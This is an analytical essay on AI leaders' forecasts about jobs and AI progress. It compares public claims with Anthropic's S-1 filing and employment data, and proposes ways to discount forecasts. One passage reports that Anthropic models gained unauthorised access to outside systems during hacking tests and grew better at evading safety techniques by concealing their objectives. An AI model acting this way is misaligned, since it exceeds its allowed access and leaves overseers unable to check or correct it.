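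Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave the shortest deadline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated" by AI within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027 (The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*). Fortune (2026) turned this forecast about tasks into one about people, writing that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck".

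### Unemployment at 4 percent

The latest official American unemployment rate is 4.0 percent, for November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). A rate of 10 percent would mean about 10 million more people out of work. Graduates, who hold most white-collar jobs, have a lower rate than average. It was 2.6 percent in October for people aged 25 and over with a degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs in a year. The information industry, which includes publishing and some software firms, lost about 33,000 jobs in the three months to October.

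A low unemployment rate can hide a weak job market. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but the rate still fell because 178,000 people left the labour force, as Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, even slow job growth can keep unemployment from rising. In October, about 6 million people wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, mostly because they weren't looking. Counting all of them would raise the rate to about 7.4 percent, still well below Amodei's range.

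Anthropic's economists haven't found the predicted effect. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, measured each occupation's exposure by combining what AI could do in theory with what people use Claude for, giving more weight to automated uses. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. He also didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). His forecast period ends in July 2027, nearly three years before Amodei's, so both men could still be right.

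Eighteen months of low unemployment are only weak evidence against a five-year prediction. Suppose a reader thought there was a 25 percent chance that unemployment would reach 10 percent by May 2030. The chance that the rate would still be low now might be 60 percent if the prediction were right and 90 percent if it were wrong. Seeing the low rate should then reduce the reader's estimate from 25 percent to about 18 percent.

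### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence for Amodei's concern is about people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. The young workers in exposed jobs are therefore 19 percent below where they would be if they had kept pace:

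1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Employment has fallen most in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them, and is flat or rising where they use it as an aid.

The researchers call these findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, using data from firms whose records go back to 2018.

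| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

The last estimate is small relative to its standard error, so the true gap could be zero. Employers may have cut back on new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may have reduced demand for graduates in particular, since language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

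*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) offers the main challenge to AI as the cause. It uses monthly unemployment-insurance records from 2015 to October 2025. In exposed occupations, the risk of claiming unemployment benefits began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off. The risk rose along with interest rates, and once the researchers allowed for that, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost no additional change in that risk.

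People who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits, so these records are of little use for studying the young workers in the Stanford study. To study them, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that something other than AI started the decline. But the LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024, and the Stanford gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI is a more plausible cause of this recent widening than of the original decline.

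Research on whole workforces mostly finds that AI has had little effect on employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. It also cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts.

Even if AI caused the whole Stanford gap, the effect would be smaller than Amodei's figures. If the gap keeps growing at the past year's pace, it will reach about 36 percent in May 2030. Losing half of all entry-level jobs also wouldn't raise unemployment to 10 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. If half of the young workers in those occupations lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by less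 than three points, to about 7 percent. For it to reach 10 percent, many older workers would also have to lose their jobs, and there is no sign of that yet.

### From ability to economic effect

AI met or beat many capability forecasts in 2026 while unemployment hardly moved. One reason is that a job contains many tasks. McCrory found no occupation in the Labor Department's database where people use Claude for every task, and someone still has to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

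Automating most of a job can lower employment, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper. If a firm has 100 workers and AI takes over 90 percent of the work in each unit it sells, the firm needs only 10 workers to sell the same amount. It needs all 100 if sales grow tenfold, and more than 100 if sales grow further.

| Growth in sales | Workers needed |
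|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 3 times | 30 |
| 10 times | 100 |
| 20 times | 200 |

Economists call it the Jevons paradox when something becomes cheaper to use and its total use rises, as Jevons described in a nineteenth-century study of coal. Altman relied on this effect in July 2025, when he said programmers were ten times more productive but the world might want a hundred or a thousand times more software. The effect is much less likely to protect auditors' jobs, because a company needs a limited number of audits a year. Sales also take time to grow and workers take time to move, and Lichtenberg points out that AI may improve too fast to allow that time.

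Firms also have to decide to use the technology. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, finds that adoption has accelerated but remains uneven. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities concluded that it could automate more white-collar work than they had thought, but didn't change their hiring plans. Cost can be an obstacle too. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a repost of an article by Tencent's technology news service, quotes an Nvidia executive as saying that computing costs far more than staff on some projects. It also reports, without naming a source, that about half the companies that cut customer-service jobs because of AI plan to hire people again after problems with quality. If that is accurate, Altman's "totally gone" was premature even for customer service, the example he chose.

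Companies often shrink by not replacing people who leave, which is slow. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the company replaces half of them, it takes more than 13 years to halve its workforce. Entry-level jobs can empty much sooner, because the people in them move up after a few years. This may be why the effects have appeared among young workers and not in the unemployment rate. It also makes Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs more plausible than his prediction about unemployment.

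### Who changed position in 2026

Altman spoke first, at a bank's conference in Sydney on 26 May. He said OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talked about, though he said it "still may" come (Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026)).

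Suleyman followed on 8 June, saying on a podcast that he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not replace their roles (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). He presented this as a clarification. His February prediction was also about tasks, but it said AI would fully automate them, which is a much stronger claim than saying AI would help people with them.

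In August, Altman said he had been wrong in 2023 to think that GPT-4 would quickly disrupt business, with the software industry "up for grabs right away". He explained that "the economy just has so much inertia" because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way (Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*).

Altman changed his view less than the headlines suggested, since he had already told the bankers in July 2025 that new technologies don't end work. He gave up an expectation about how soon entry-level jobs would disappear, but he had never publicly given a date for it. He didn't withdraw his prediction about customer service.

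Mousicos and Wallstreetcn both count Amodei among the leaders who changed their minds, referring to his remarks in May that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes about ten times as productive. But Lichtenberg reports that in June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". That month The News International reported that he had repeated to ABC News the figures of 10 to 20 percent unemployment and half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost. In the Bloomberg interview where he rejected the charge of "doom marketing", he said he was "still of the same order of concern", although Jensen Huang had called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous". He may have said this before the May remarks, since a photograph in Lichtenberg's article shows him in an interview with the same Bloomberg presenter on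 30 April. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), published in June, also discusses AI as a "general substitute for human labor".

Amodei therefore changed his emphasis for a month but didn't withdraw the forecast. The May remark fits the forecast because a worker gains from automation while some of the job still needs a person, and loses the job if AI later does the rest. It is less clear whether he moved the deadline. The News International gives no dates for the ABC version, and a five-year period starting in June 2026 would end in 2031.

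### Data, share offerings or public hostility

People have attributed the new tone to the employment figures, the companies' plans to sell shares, or the public's dislike of AI. We would expect a different pattern under each explanation.

| Explanation | Who should change | When | Capability forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment data | Leaders who expected large job losses by now | As the figures come in | Unchanged |
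| Share offerings | Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Shortly before filing | Unchanged or bolder, since they describe the product |
| Public hostility | All leaders who need public goodwill | As opinion worsens | Frightening ones soften too |
| What happened | Altman and Suleyman, but not Amodei | May to August 2026 | Altman's unchanged, Suleyman's weaker |

The employment data fit what Altman said. He separated the technology from its economic effects, and OpenAI kept its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei's refusal to change his forecast isn't much evidence against this explanation, because the period it covered was only just beginning. But the data don't explain the timing. Unemployment stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October, and the gap for young workers was widening, which should have made Altman more worried about entry-level jobs. In Sydney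 he cited no figures, and instead described letting an AI answer his messages and then going back to answering some himself. The data explain Suleyman's change even less well, since four months of data couldn't refute an 18-month forecast.

OpenAI's planned share offering explains Altman's timing better. The week before the Sydney conference, Reuters reported that OpenAI would file confidentially for an offering within weeks, and in October 2025 it had reported that the company might seek a valuation of $1 trillion. Bob Hutchins, a consultant quoted by Wallstreetcn, says companies can't win over bankers and small investors while predicting social collapse. But by early July Anthropic had also filed confidentially, and Amodei had just repeated his warning. In 2025 he had suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue, which he said was not in his economic interest. McCrory's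 reassuring essay suited a company about to sell shares, but it also contradicted the impression Amodei had given. A share offering explains little about Suleyman, because Microsoft went public decades ago. It also doesn't explain why talk of automating the economy would scare off public investors when Anthropic had used it to attract private ones in 2023.

Altman's own words lend some support to the idea that public hostility led leaders to change their predictions. In August he complained that people building AI had made it sound "really scary", both by giving odds that it would destroy the world and by saying that half of all jobs would disappear. Wallstreetcn paraphrases the economist David Autor as making a similar point, that claiming your product will wreck society is terrible advertising. Hostility could also explain Suleyman's change, since Microsoft needs the goodwill of office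 workers, but the company needed that goodwill just as much in February. Amodei faced the same public and kept warning. And in September, a few weeks after complaining about scary talk, Altman backed Amodei's call to slow AI development, which was unlikely to calm people.

None of the three explanations fits all three men, who may have had different reasons. Leaders' public statements also may not reflect what they think about jobs. Axios wrote in May 2025 that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same deep concern as Amodei. If the share offering was Altman's main reason, we should expect him to become more willing to warn about jobs once OpenAI has sold its shares, even if unemployment is still near 4 percent. If the data was his main reason, we should expect him to start warning again only when the job losses appear.

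## Whether companies say the same thing when being wrong is costly

A chief executive who gets a date wrong in an interview loses little, but a company that misstates something important in the document it files before selling shares can owe the buyers billions of dollars. Anthropic filed such a document, a Form S-1, on 26 October 2026 and sold shares three weeks later. Readers can therefore compare its public forecasts with what it told investors in the S-1.

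### Why a prospectus has many dangers and few dates

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the filing misstated an important fact or was misleading because it left one out. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable, unless they can show they checked the facts with reasonable care.

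If a false statement makes the shares fall below the offering price, buyers can recover up to the difference. Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. At $83 each, that is about 980 million shares. If a false statement made the price fall to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in all.

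Companies that are already public have more freedom to predict. A "safe harbour" in a 1995 US law protects their forecasts from most lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and includes meaningful warnings. It doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Microsoft could put a date for AGI in its annual report at much less legal risk than Anthropic could in its S-1.

In a 2015 case about the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company left out facts that undercut it. Suppose Anthropic had written in an S-1 that it believed powerful AI would emerge by early 2027, and that hadn't happened. Lawyers for investors who bought the shares could have demanded internal emails and asked employees what they had expected at the time. Few employees seem to have believed the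 official date, so their answers might have weakened the company's defense.

The sooner outsiders can check a forecast, the riskier it is to put in a filing, because buyers have at most three years from the offering to sue. They would find out within months whether a forecast for early 2027 had failed, but the deadline would pass before they could test one for 2035.

Vague optimism is much safer legally, because courts usually dismiss lawsuits based on "puffery", meaning praise too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's video for investors, in which Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", a claim that would be very hard to prove wrong in court.

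Companies run a risk when they warn investors of too little. The securities regulator requires them to describe their main risks, and leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit if it comes about, while adding another page of warnings is almost no burden. Companies also have to keep their warnings current. Appeals courts have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing problems that had already happened as mere possibilities.

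### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic forecast in its S-1 that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater effect than industrialisation, electricity or the internet (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic gave no deadline, and "rapidly" could mean five years or thirty.

Anthropic's IPO filing seems to leave out the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) and *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) both pick out the filing's most startling passages. Neither mentions a date for powerful AI, although a date only months away would have been hard to overlook.

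The missing date is very weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't believe its forecast, because its lawyers would have wanted the date removed either way. Suppose a sincere company would leave out such a date 95 percent of the time and an insincere one 99 percent of the time. A reader who had put the chance that Anthropic is sincere at 50 percent should lower it to 49 percent.

Anthropic was more specific about AI's role in its own work. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that research, and that a flaw in one model could pass into its successors and compound. These statements fit what Anthropic tells the public. Its essay *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code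 each engineer contributed per day, but acknowledged, without the threat of a lawsuit from investors, that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Some of the dangers in the filing had already occurred. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills, though the company found no evidence that they had pursued goals of their own. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become worse at measuring their alignment. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

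Anthropic also faced political risks. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology because it wouldn't allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. Nolan also found nationalisation and Amodei's own reputation among the risks.

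Anthropic put federal contracts at risk by refusing the government's terms. That is better evidence that its leaders worry about misuse than any number of written warnings, but it isn't evidence about when they expect powerful AI.

### Extreme warnings, or mild ones

Reporters found the filing strikingly alarming. Mills called its risk factors the "wildest" in the history of public offerings, and Nolan used almost the same words. Its length was less unusual. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

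The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could well kill everyone, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems in controlling AI as ordinary engineering. He thinks the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

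The reporters compared Anthropic's S-1 with those of other companies, which don't warn that their products might end humanity. Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own leaders say elsewhere, and by that standard it is mild.

| Subject | What Anthropic or Amodei told the public | What Anthropic wrote in the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | It "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | AI "will rapidly transform every sector" |
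| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance at 10 to 25 percent | "Concerns have been raised" about existential risks |
| Jobs | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | AI's advance "could create significant disruption" |
| AI research | AI has greatly increased each engineer's output of code | Models "increasingly perform our research" |

Mowshowitz's complaint about grammar is partly justified. The full sentence attributes the concerns to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers and regulators, which is true but doesn't commit Anthropic to sharing them. An investor would learn more from the 10 to 25 percent figure that Nolan attributes to Amodei.

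Warning buyers about human extinction should hardly affect the share price. Someone who avoids Anthropic's shares for fear of extinction gains nothing, since no other investment would pay out either. A warning that customers might leave gives investors a much better reason to pay less. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78. They closed their first day at just over $97, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The warnings may well be sincere, but they cost Anthropic too little to prove it.

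The bigger difference between Anthropic's public and legal statements may be about its plans. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown. In October, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Mowshowitz also concluded that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A company could hold both positions if it wants everyone to slow down but expects to race if they don't. Still, the essay alone would give readers a very different impression of Anthropic's plans than the filing would.

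### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic made its boldest legal statement about AI progress when it amended the filing. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it sees its models' abilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

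| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
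| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the last two statements can both be true, although they look contradictory, because Anthropic was judging one released model on 9 November and predicting the course of its research on 10 November. Anthropic told investors that its decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

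The statement of 10 November is therefore partly a forecast. It is better than most company forecasts because Anthropic had defined the event in advance and made the statement where its directors and banks could be liable for carelessness. But the statement gives no date by which the expected acceleration must occur, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold.

The law may explain the timing, because once METR had published its estimate, Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by still describing the acceleration as something that might happen. Cotra thought on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's data, the faster progress goes back to October 2025, a year before Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise an acceleration late.

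Investors who had read that the business depended on AI improving AI could take the announcement as good news, so it wasn't against Anthropic's interests either. But it would be strange for a company to invent such a claim in a document that its banks had to check, days after outsiders had studied its internal data and reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic's public and legal statements agree on this subject, and there is outside evidence for both.

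OpenAI's public offering will provide another comparison. Parekh writes that the company has confidentially filed a draft and that people now expect the offering in 2027. If the public version includes OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, that would be much stronger evidence of confidence than Altman's announcement was. Its lawyers' caution would be enough to explain leaving the target out.

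### What $800 billion of computing shows

Anthropic has also committed to buy or lease computing, and it can't easily back out. Mowshowitz and Parekh put these commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Mills puts them at $750 billion. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives a lower total of more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, about half of it owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The totals probably differ because the writers included different contracts.

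These are large sums even for Anthropic, which had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*. That is a rate of $68 billion a year. Huxiu reports that computing and infrastructure took 48 percent of revenue in the first half of the year. If that share stays the same and Anthropic pays evenly over eight to ten years, a simple division shows how much revenue it needs:

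revenue needed = yearly computing bill ÷ 0.48

| Total commitments | Yearly bill | Yearly revenue needed | Compared with the third quarter's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $530 billion | $53–66 billion | $110–138 billion | 1.6 to 2 times |
| $800 billion | $80–100 billion | $167–208 billion | 2.5 to 3.1 times |

So the contracts make sense if Anthropic's revenue roughly triples. Revenue grew by 45 percent from the second quarter to the third. At that rate it would triple in nine months, and at 10 percent a quarter it would triple in about three years. Either could happen without AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners. A company that expected AI to improve only moderately, but many more firms to adopt it, could have signed the same contracts. The commitments are therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects much more demand, but poor evidence that it expects powerful AI by any particular date.

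Even as evidence of expected demand, the contracts are weaker than their size suggests, because most of the money would have to come from future customers, shareholders and lenders. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, about a sixth of an $800 billion bill. If those groups don't provide the rest, the suppliers will be left with half-empty data centres. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, so they gain as owners if investors take a large order as a sign of growth.

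The people who decide how much to buy don't bear a share of the loss that matches their control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a special share that carries no right to profits. They also own other shares, but their control doesn't depend on how many.

Suppose a founder would gain $10 billion if a huge computing contract paid off. Signing is worthwhile if the chance of success is higher than

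loss ÷ (gain + loss)

If the founder had to bear the full $50 billion loss, the chance of success would have to be above 83 percent. If the founder could lose only their own $5 billion of shares, a 34 percent chance would be enough. In that case, the signature would show that the founder thinks success is possible, but not that they think it is likely.

The contracts would still hurt the company if demand fell short. Mills reports that some require minimum payments however little computing Anthropic needs, while its customers can quickly cut their own use. If Anthropic missed one obligation, it could default on others and lose access to the computers it runs on. Founders who care about leading the field would then lose that position too, whatever happened to their shares.

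Anthropic also disclosed that it had underestimated how much computing it would need. Perhaps it couldn't get or afford more at the time. But it may have based its purchases on a more cautious forecast than the one on its web page. If so, its private planning was too pessimistic during the same period that its public date was too early.

### Insiders who sell

People who are sure that a company's value is about to multiply have a reason to keep their shares. The first page of Anthropic's S-1 shows that some existing holders planned to sell shares in the offering and that Anthropic would get none of the money from those sales. The first version of the filing left the number of shares blank.

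Such sales are weak evidence of doubt. A venture fund has to return money to its own investors whatever it thinks of AI, and an employee whose wealth is nearly all in one company has good reason to sell some shares even if optimistic. Sales by the few people who make the forecasts would be stronger evidence, especially if they sold most of their shares. Insiders in American offerings usually agree not to sell more shares for about six months. If Anthropic's insiders did, that period ends in May 2027, soon after the company's predicted date for powerful AI.

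### Google DeepMind's two accounts of AI-aided research

Google DeepMind described AI's contribution to its progress in two ways within about two months. In October 2026, it reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. It said its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Then, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

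Both can be true, because AI can be responsible for much of the progress without making it faster. Suppose a lab's models improved by ten points last year, entirely through human work and more computing power. This year the same effort yields only seven points because the easy ideas have run out, but AI contributes another three, so the models again improve by ten. An engineer looking at a chart of these scores would correctly report no speed-up, while one of the lab's leaders could correctly call AI a major factor.

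The two statements may also be about different things. The News International's headline credits AI with faster releases of Gemini, Google's family of models. A lab that releases four improvements a year instead of two, each half the size, releases models more often, but its capability index rises at the same rate.

The two statements are harder to reconcile on what caused the recent gains. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, and in October the lab attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation. If Kavukcuoglu was thinking mainly of Argon, he explained the same result differently. He may have had later work in mind, or the lab may have counted AI's help as part of that investment.

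Neither statement carried the liability of an S-1. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is already public, and investors who sue over its ordinary public statements generally have to show that the speaker knew they were false or was reckless. The October report deserves more weight on whether progress has accelerated, because it refers to an internal index that Google's staff could check, while "major factor" has no agreed meaning.

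Incentives could still have shaped the report. In October, legislators were considering how to control AI that speeds up AI research, so a finding of no acceleration suited a company that might face such rules. By the end of November, Anthropic had completed a record share offering and had told investors that it had met its acceleration threshold, so a rival had more reason to say that its own AI was helping too. Google DeepMind could settle most of the question by publishing its index up to November, with an estimate of how much more slowly it would have risen without AI.

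## How policymakers and researchers can discount and use these forecasts

An official who hears that AI will soon do its own research has to decide how far to believe the claim, and then whether to do anything about it. Six steps keep the two decisions apart:

1. Classify the statement as a forecast, a possibility, a target, a conditional warning or a claim about the present.
2. Write resolution criteria, if the speaker hasn't supplied them.
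3. Work out which way the speaker's interests push on balance.
4. Apply a delay factor taken from the record.
5. Compare the result with measured trends and with forecasters outside the company.
6. Decide what to do, given the costs of acting too early and too late.

OpenAI's plan to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 is a good test case because governments may need to prepare for such a system and the outcome is still open. The date is a target, so it isn't necessarily when OpenAI expects to succeed. Officials who can ask the company should find out how likely it thinks it is to meet the target.

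Resolution criteria take more work, since people could argue for years about what counts as a "true" automated researcher. Under one possible rule, outside scientists would choose ten open research questions in March 2028. OpenAI's system would pass if it worked on them for a month without human help and wrote at least five papers that reviewers, not knowing the author, judged good enough for a leading conference. People will object to the details, but agreeing on them is much easier before anyone knows the result.

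When a term is too broad to test, a vote can decide whether a forecast that uses it has come true. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey, counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of a standing panel agree that it exists. Under the definition the panel applies, the system must be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

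OpenAI mostly benefits from forecasting early dates, which attract investors and recruits. Missing a target badly would embarrass the company, but probably not enough to outweigh that benefit.

### How far a claim should move an estimate

Suppose the official starts by giving an automated researcher a 20 percent chance of arriving by March 2028, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A company that gains from early dates then says it is coming. If the company would say so 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5:

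new odds = 0.25 × (90 ÷ 60) = 0.375

new probability = 0.375 ÷ 1.375 = 27 percent

All the percentages here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI companies make such claims when they are false.

| What the official hears | Chance of hearing it if the system is coming | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains from early dates says the system is coming | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
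| A company that would lose by saying so says it is coming | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| A company that gains from early dates doesn't say it | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |

A company makes a statement against interest if, for example, it has lobbied against limits on automated research and then tells the regulator that its own system will soon be subject to them. Such a company would usually keep quiet even if the system were coming. Its statement deserves more weight because the company would almost never make it if it weren't true.

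When a company that usually promotes its forecast dates stops giving them, its silence should change a reader's estimate more than another such forecast would. This holds only if the company was free to speak, so it doesn't apply to the missing date in Anthropic's S-1.

Repeated claims are easy to overcount. One leader who says the same thing in five interviews has given the official one piece of evidence. If five leaders made the same claim and each claim were independent evidence with a ratio of 1.5, the estimate would rise to 66 percent. But the leaders of AI companies compete for the same investors, read the same test results and know one another's forecast dates, so their claims are not independent. The right estimate is between 27 and 66 percent, probably nearer to 27.

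### From "six months" to six to 18

A delay factor is a simpler tool, and it gives a date instead of a probability. Todd's rule of reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 amounts to a factor of 1 to 3. The factor multiplies the wait the speaker announced, starting from the day of the announcement:

likely arrival = date of statement + (1 to 3) × stated wait

In October 2025, Altman set a target 29 months away, so the rule gives a range from March 2028 to January 2033. To get a probability for a particular date, the official has to estimate how likely the system is to arrive in each part of the range and how likely it is to fall outside it. The table assumes a 25 percent chance that the system arrives by the target date, a 60 percent chance that it arrives later in the range, spread evenly over that period, and a 15 percent chance that it arrives after the range or never.

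| By | Delay factor | Chance that the system has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 1 | 25% |
| December 2029 | 1.7 | 47% |
| December 2030 | 2.1 | 59% |
| January 2033 | 3 | 85% |

The 25 percent is close to the 27 percent from the likelihood ratio, but both rest on assumed numbers, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is right. The official also shouldn't apply one discount on top of the other. The track record already reflects any bias in the companies' forecasts, so lowering the 25 percent further because OpenAI needs investors would count the same bias twice. Incentives can still help the official choose a number within the range. For a speaker with a stronger motive to bias a forecast than the leaders in the record had, that number should probably be nearer to 3.

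The factor differs by speaker. OpenAI's forecast about discoveries had a factor of 0.4, while the factor for Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any person has passed 1.4 and is still rising. There are too few dated forecasts to calculate a reliable factor for each leader. Todd also found the rule after seeing the results, in a period when AI progressed unusually fast. If progress slowed, the rule would look too generous to the companies.

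Multiplying the forecast time by one to three may fail badly for long-range forecasts. The record covers predictions up to about two years ahead, and errors need not grow in proportion to the wait. The last steps towards a distant goal could take less time than the early ones if AI speeds up AI research, or the goal could take several times as long as planned if investors stop paying for larger models. A ten-year forecast would also become a range of ten to 30 years, which is too wide to help with most decisions.

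Economic claims are a different problem, because they depend on what managers, customers and legislators do with the technology. Even forecasters with nothing to sell overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. In the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI helped to analyse, the typical respondent expected AI companies' revenue to be about half the actual figure. The same group expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. No single factor could correct both errors. The best-known unemployment forecasts haven't come due, so there is no record from which to calculate a factor for them.

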